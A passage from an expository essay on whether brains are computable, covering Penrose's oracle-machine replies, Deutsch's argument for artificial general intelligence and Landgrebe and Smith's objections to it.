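Penrose could reply that nobody could know that this oracle machine was sound. The argument would then not rule out non-computable brains, but for the same reason it would not rule out computable ones. Critics such as Chalmers have long said that we might be sound programs that can't know we are sound. Penrose could also limit the argument to P-sentences, which say that an ordinary program never halts, and so exclude statements about oracle machines. But mathematicians prove theorems about oracle machines too, and it is hard to see why their understanding should fail there.

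According to Copeland and colleagues, Penrose doesn't repeat his 1994 answer in his later work or offer another, and says only that the mind is "something very mysterious". Aaronson makes a related complaint that an oracle for the halting problem seems just as "robotic" as a Turing machine. He doesn't see how such "a big hardware upgrade" would make consciousness less mysterious.

Lucas could accept that the argument rules out every oracle machine, because he didn't think physics could explain the mind. If the argument does rule them all out, it counts against the claim that a physical brain produces understanding, even if the laws of physics are non-computable.

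### From computable brains to artificial minds

Deutsch draws a positive conclusion from his principle. If a universal computer can simulate a brain, it must be possible to program a computer with the full range of human intellectual abilities. People call this artificial general intelligence. In October 2026, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith attacked this kind of inference in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They are materialists and don't claim that anything in the brain is non-computable. They have three objections:

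- Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and physics has accurate models only for artificial or highly idealized situations.
- To simulate a brain, one would need its equations and the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as a model of the surroundings with which it constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can obtain these.
- Even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events. It would not be able to predict an open environment.

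The last objection relies on non-ergodic processes, in which averages over many cases don't show what happens in a single case over time. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The money grows by 5 per cent per round on average. But after 100 rounds, a player who has won half of them has about half a per cent of the original money, while the average over all possible players is about 130 times the original. Landgrebe and Smith think human life is non-ergodic in a much more complicated way, so a program that learns from past data can't be relied on when circumstances change.

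Deutsch's inference is valid if his principle is true, but it proves only that a suitable program exists. An ordinary computer could run that program only if the constants are computable, and "possible" here allows unlimited time and memory. The table of everything a mathematician might type in a lifetime is also a suitable program, but nobody could ever build it. The brain is better evidence that artificial minds are practical, because it produces a mind with 1.5 kg of matter. If Tegmark is right that superpositions in the brain vanish almost at once, a program may be able to model neurons without tracking every possible quantum state.

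The inference doesn't need physics to be computable, either. Deutsch noted in 1985 that if a system's behaviour depended on a non-computable function, people could in principle use that system to evaluate it. So even if Penrose were right about the brain, engineers might be able to build a mind out of something other than a computer.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that knowing a program exists is different from having it. But their objection about equations and starting states applies mainly to copying a particular brain, particle by particle. An artificial mind would only need the same abilities, and there may be many ways to produce those. Evolution produced brains without a model of one, and engineers train neural networks without first writing down what the finished network should do. In a comment below his lecture on Penrose, Aaronson remarks that researchers study such networks by experiment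 because they can prove so little about them.

The objection about open environments requires a simulated brain to predict its environment, which people can't do either. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to new situations without preparation, and they say the human brain does this. An accurate simulation of a brain would respond in the same way. Whether programs that learn from data can do so is a separate question, which experiments can help answer. Landgrebe and Smith argue that many AI tests are flawed, partly because the answers had leaked into the training data, but they accept that flawed tests don't show that an ability is missing.

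They call artificial general intelligence mathematically impossible, yet they also say that their position is compatible with simulating a brain in principle. In reply to Deutsch, they defend a claim about which models people can obtain, and that depends on future methods as well as on mathematics.

In one case, physics itself would stop anyone from obtaining a model. By the no-cloning theorem, nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Aaronson asks whether a person's identity might depend on details of the brain that cannot be copied for this reason. If it does, a program that simulates a particular person perfectly could exist, but no measurement of that person's brain would be enough to find it. This would prevent anyone from making an exact copy of a person, but not from building a new mind.
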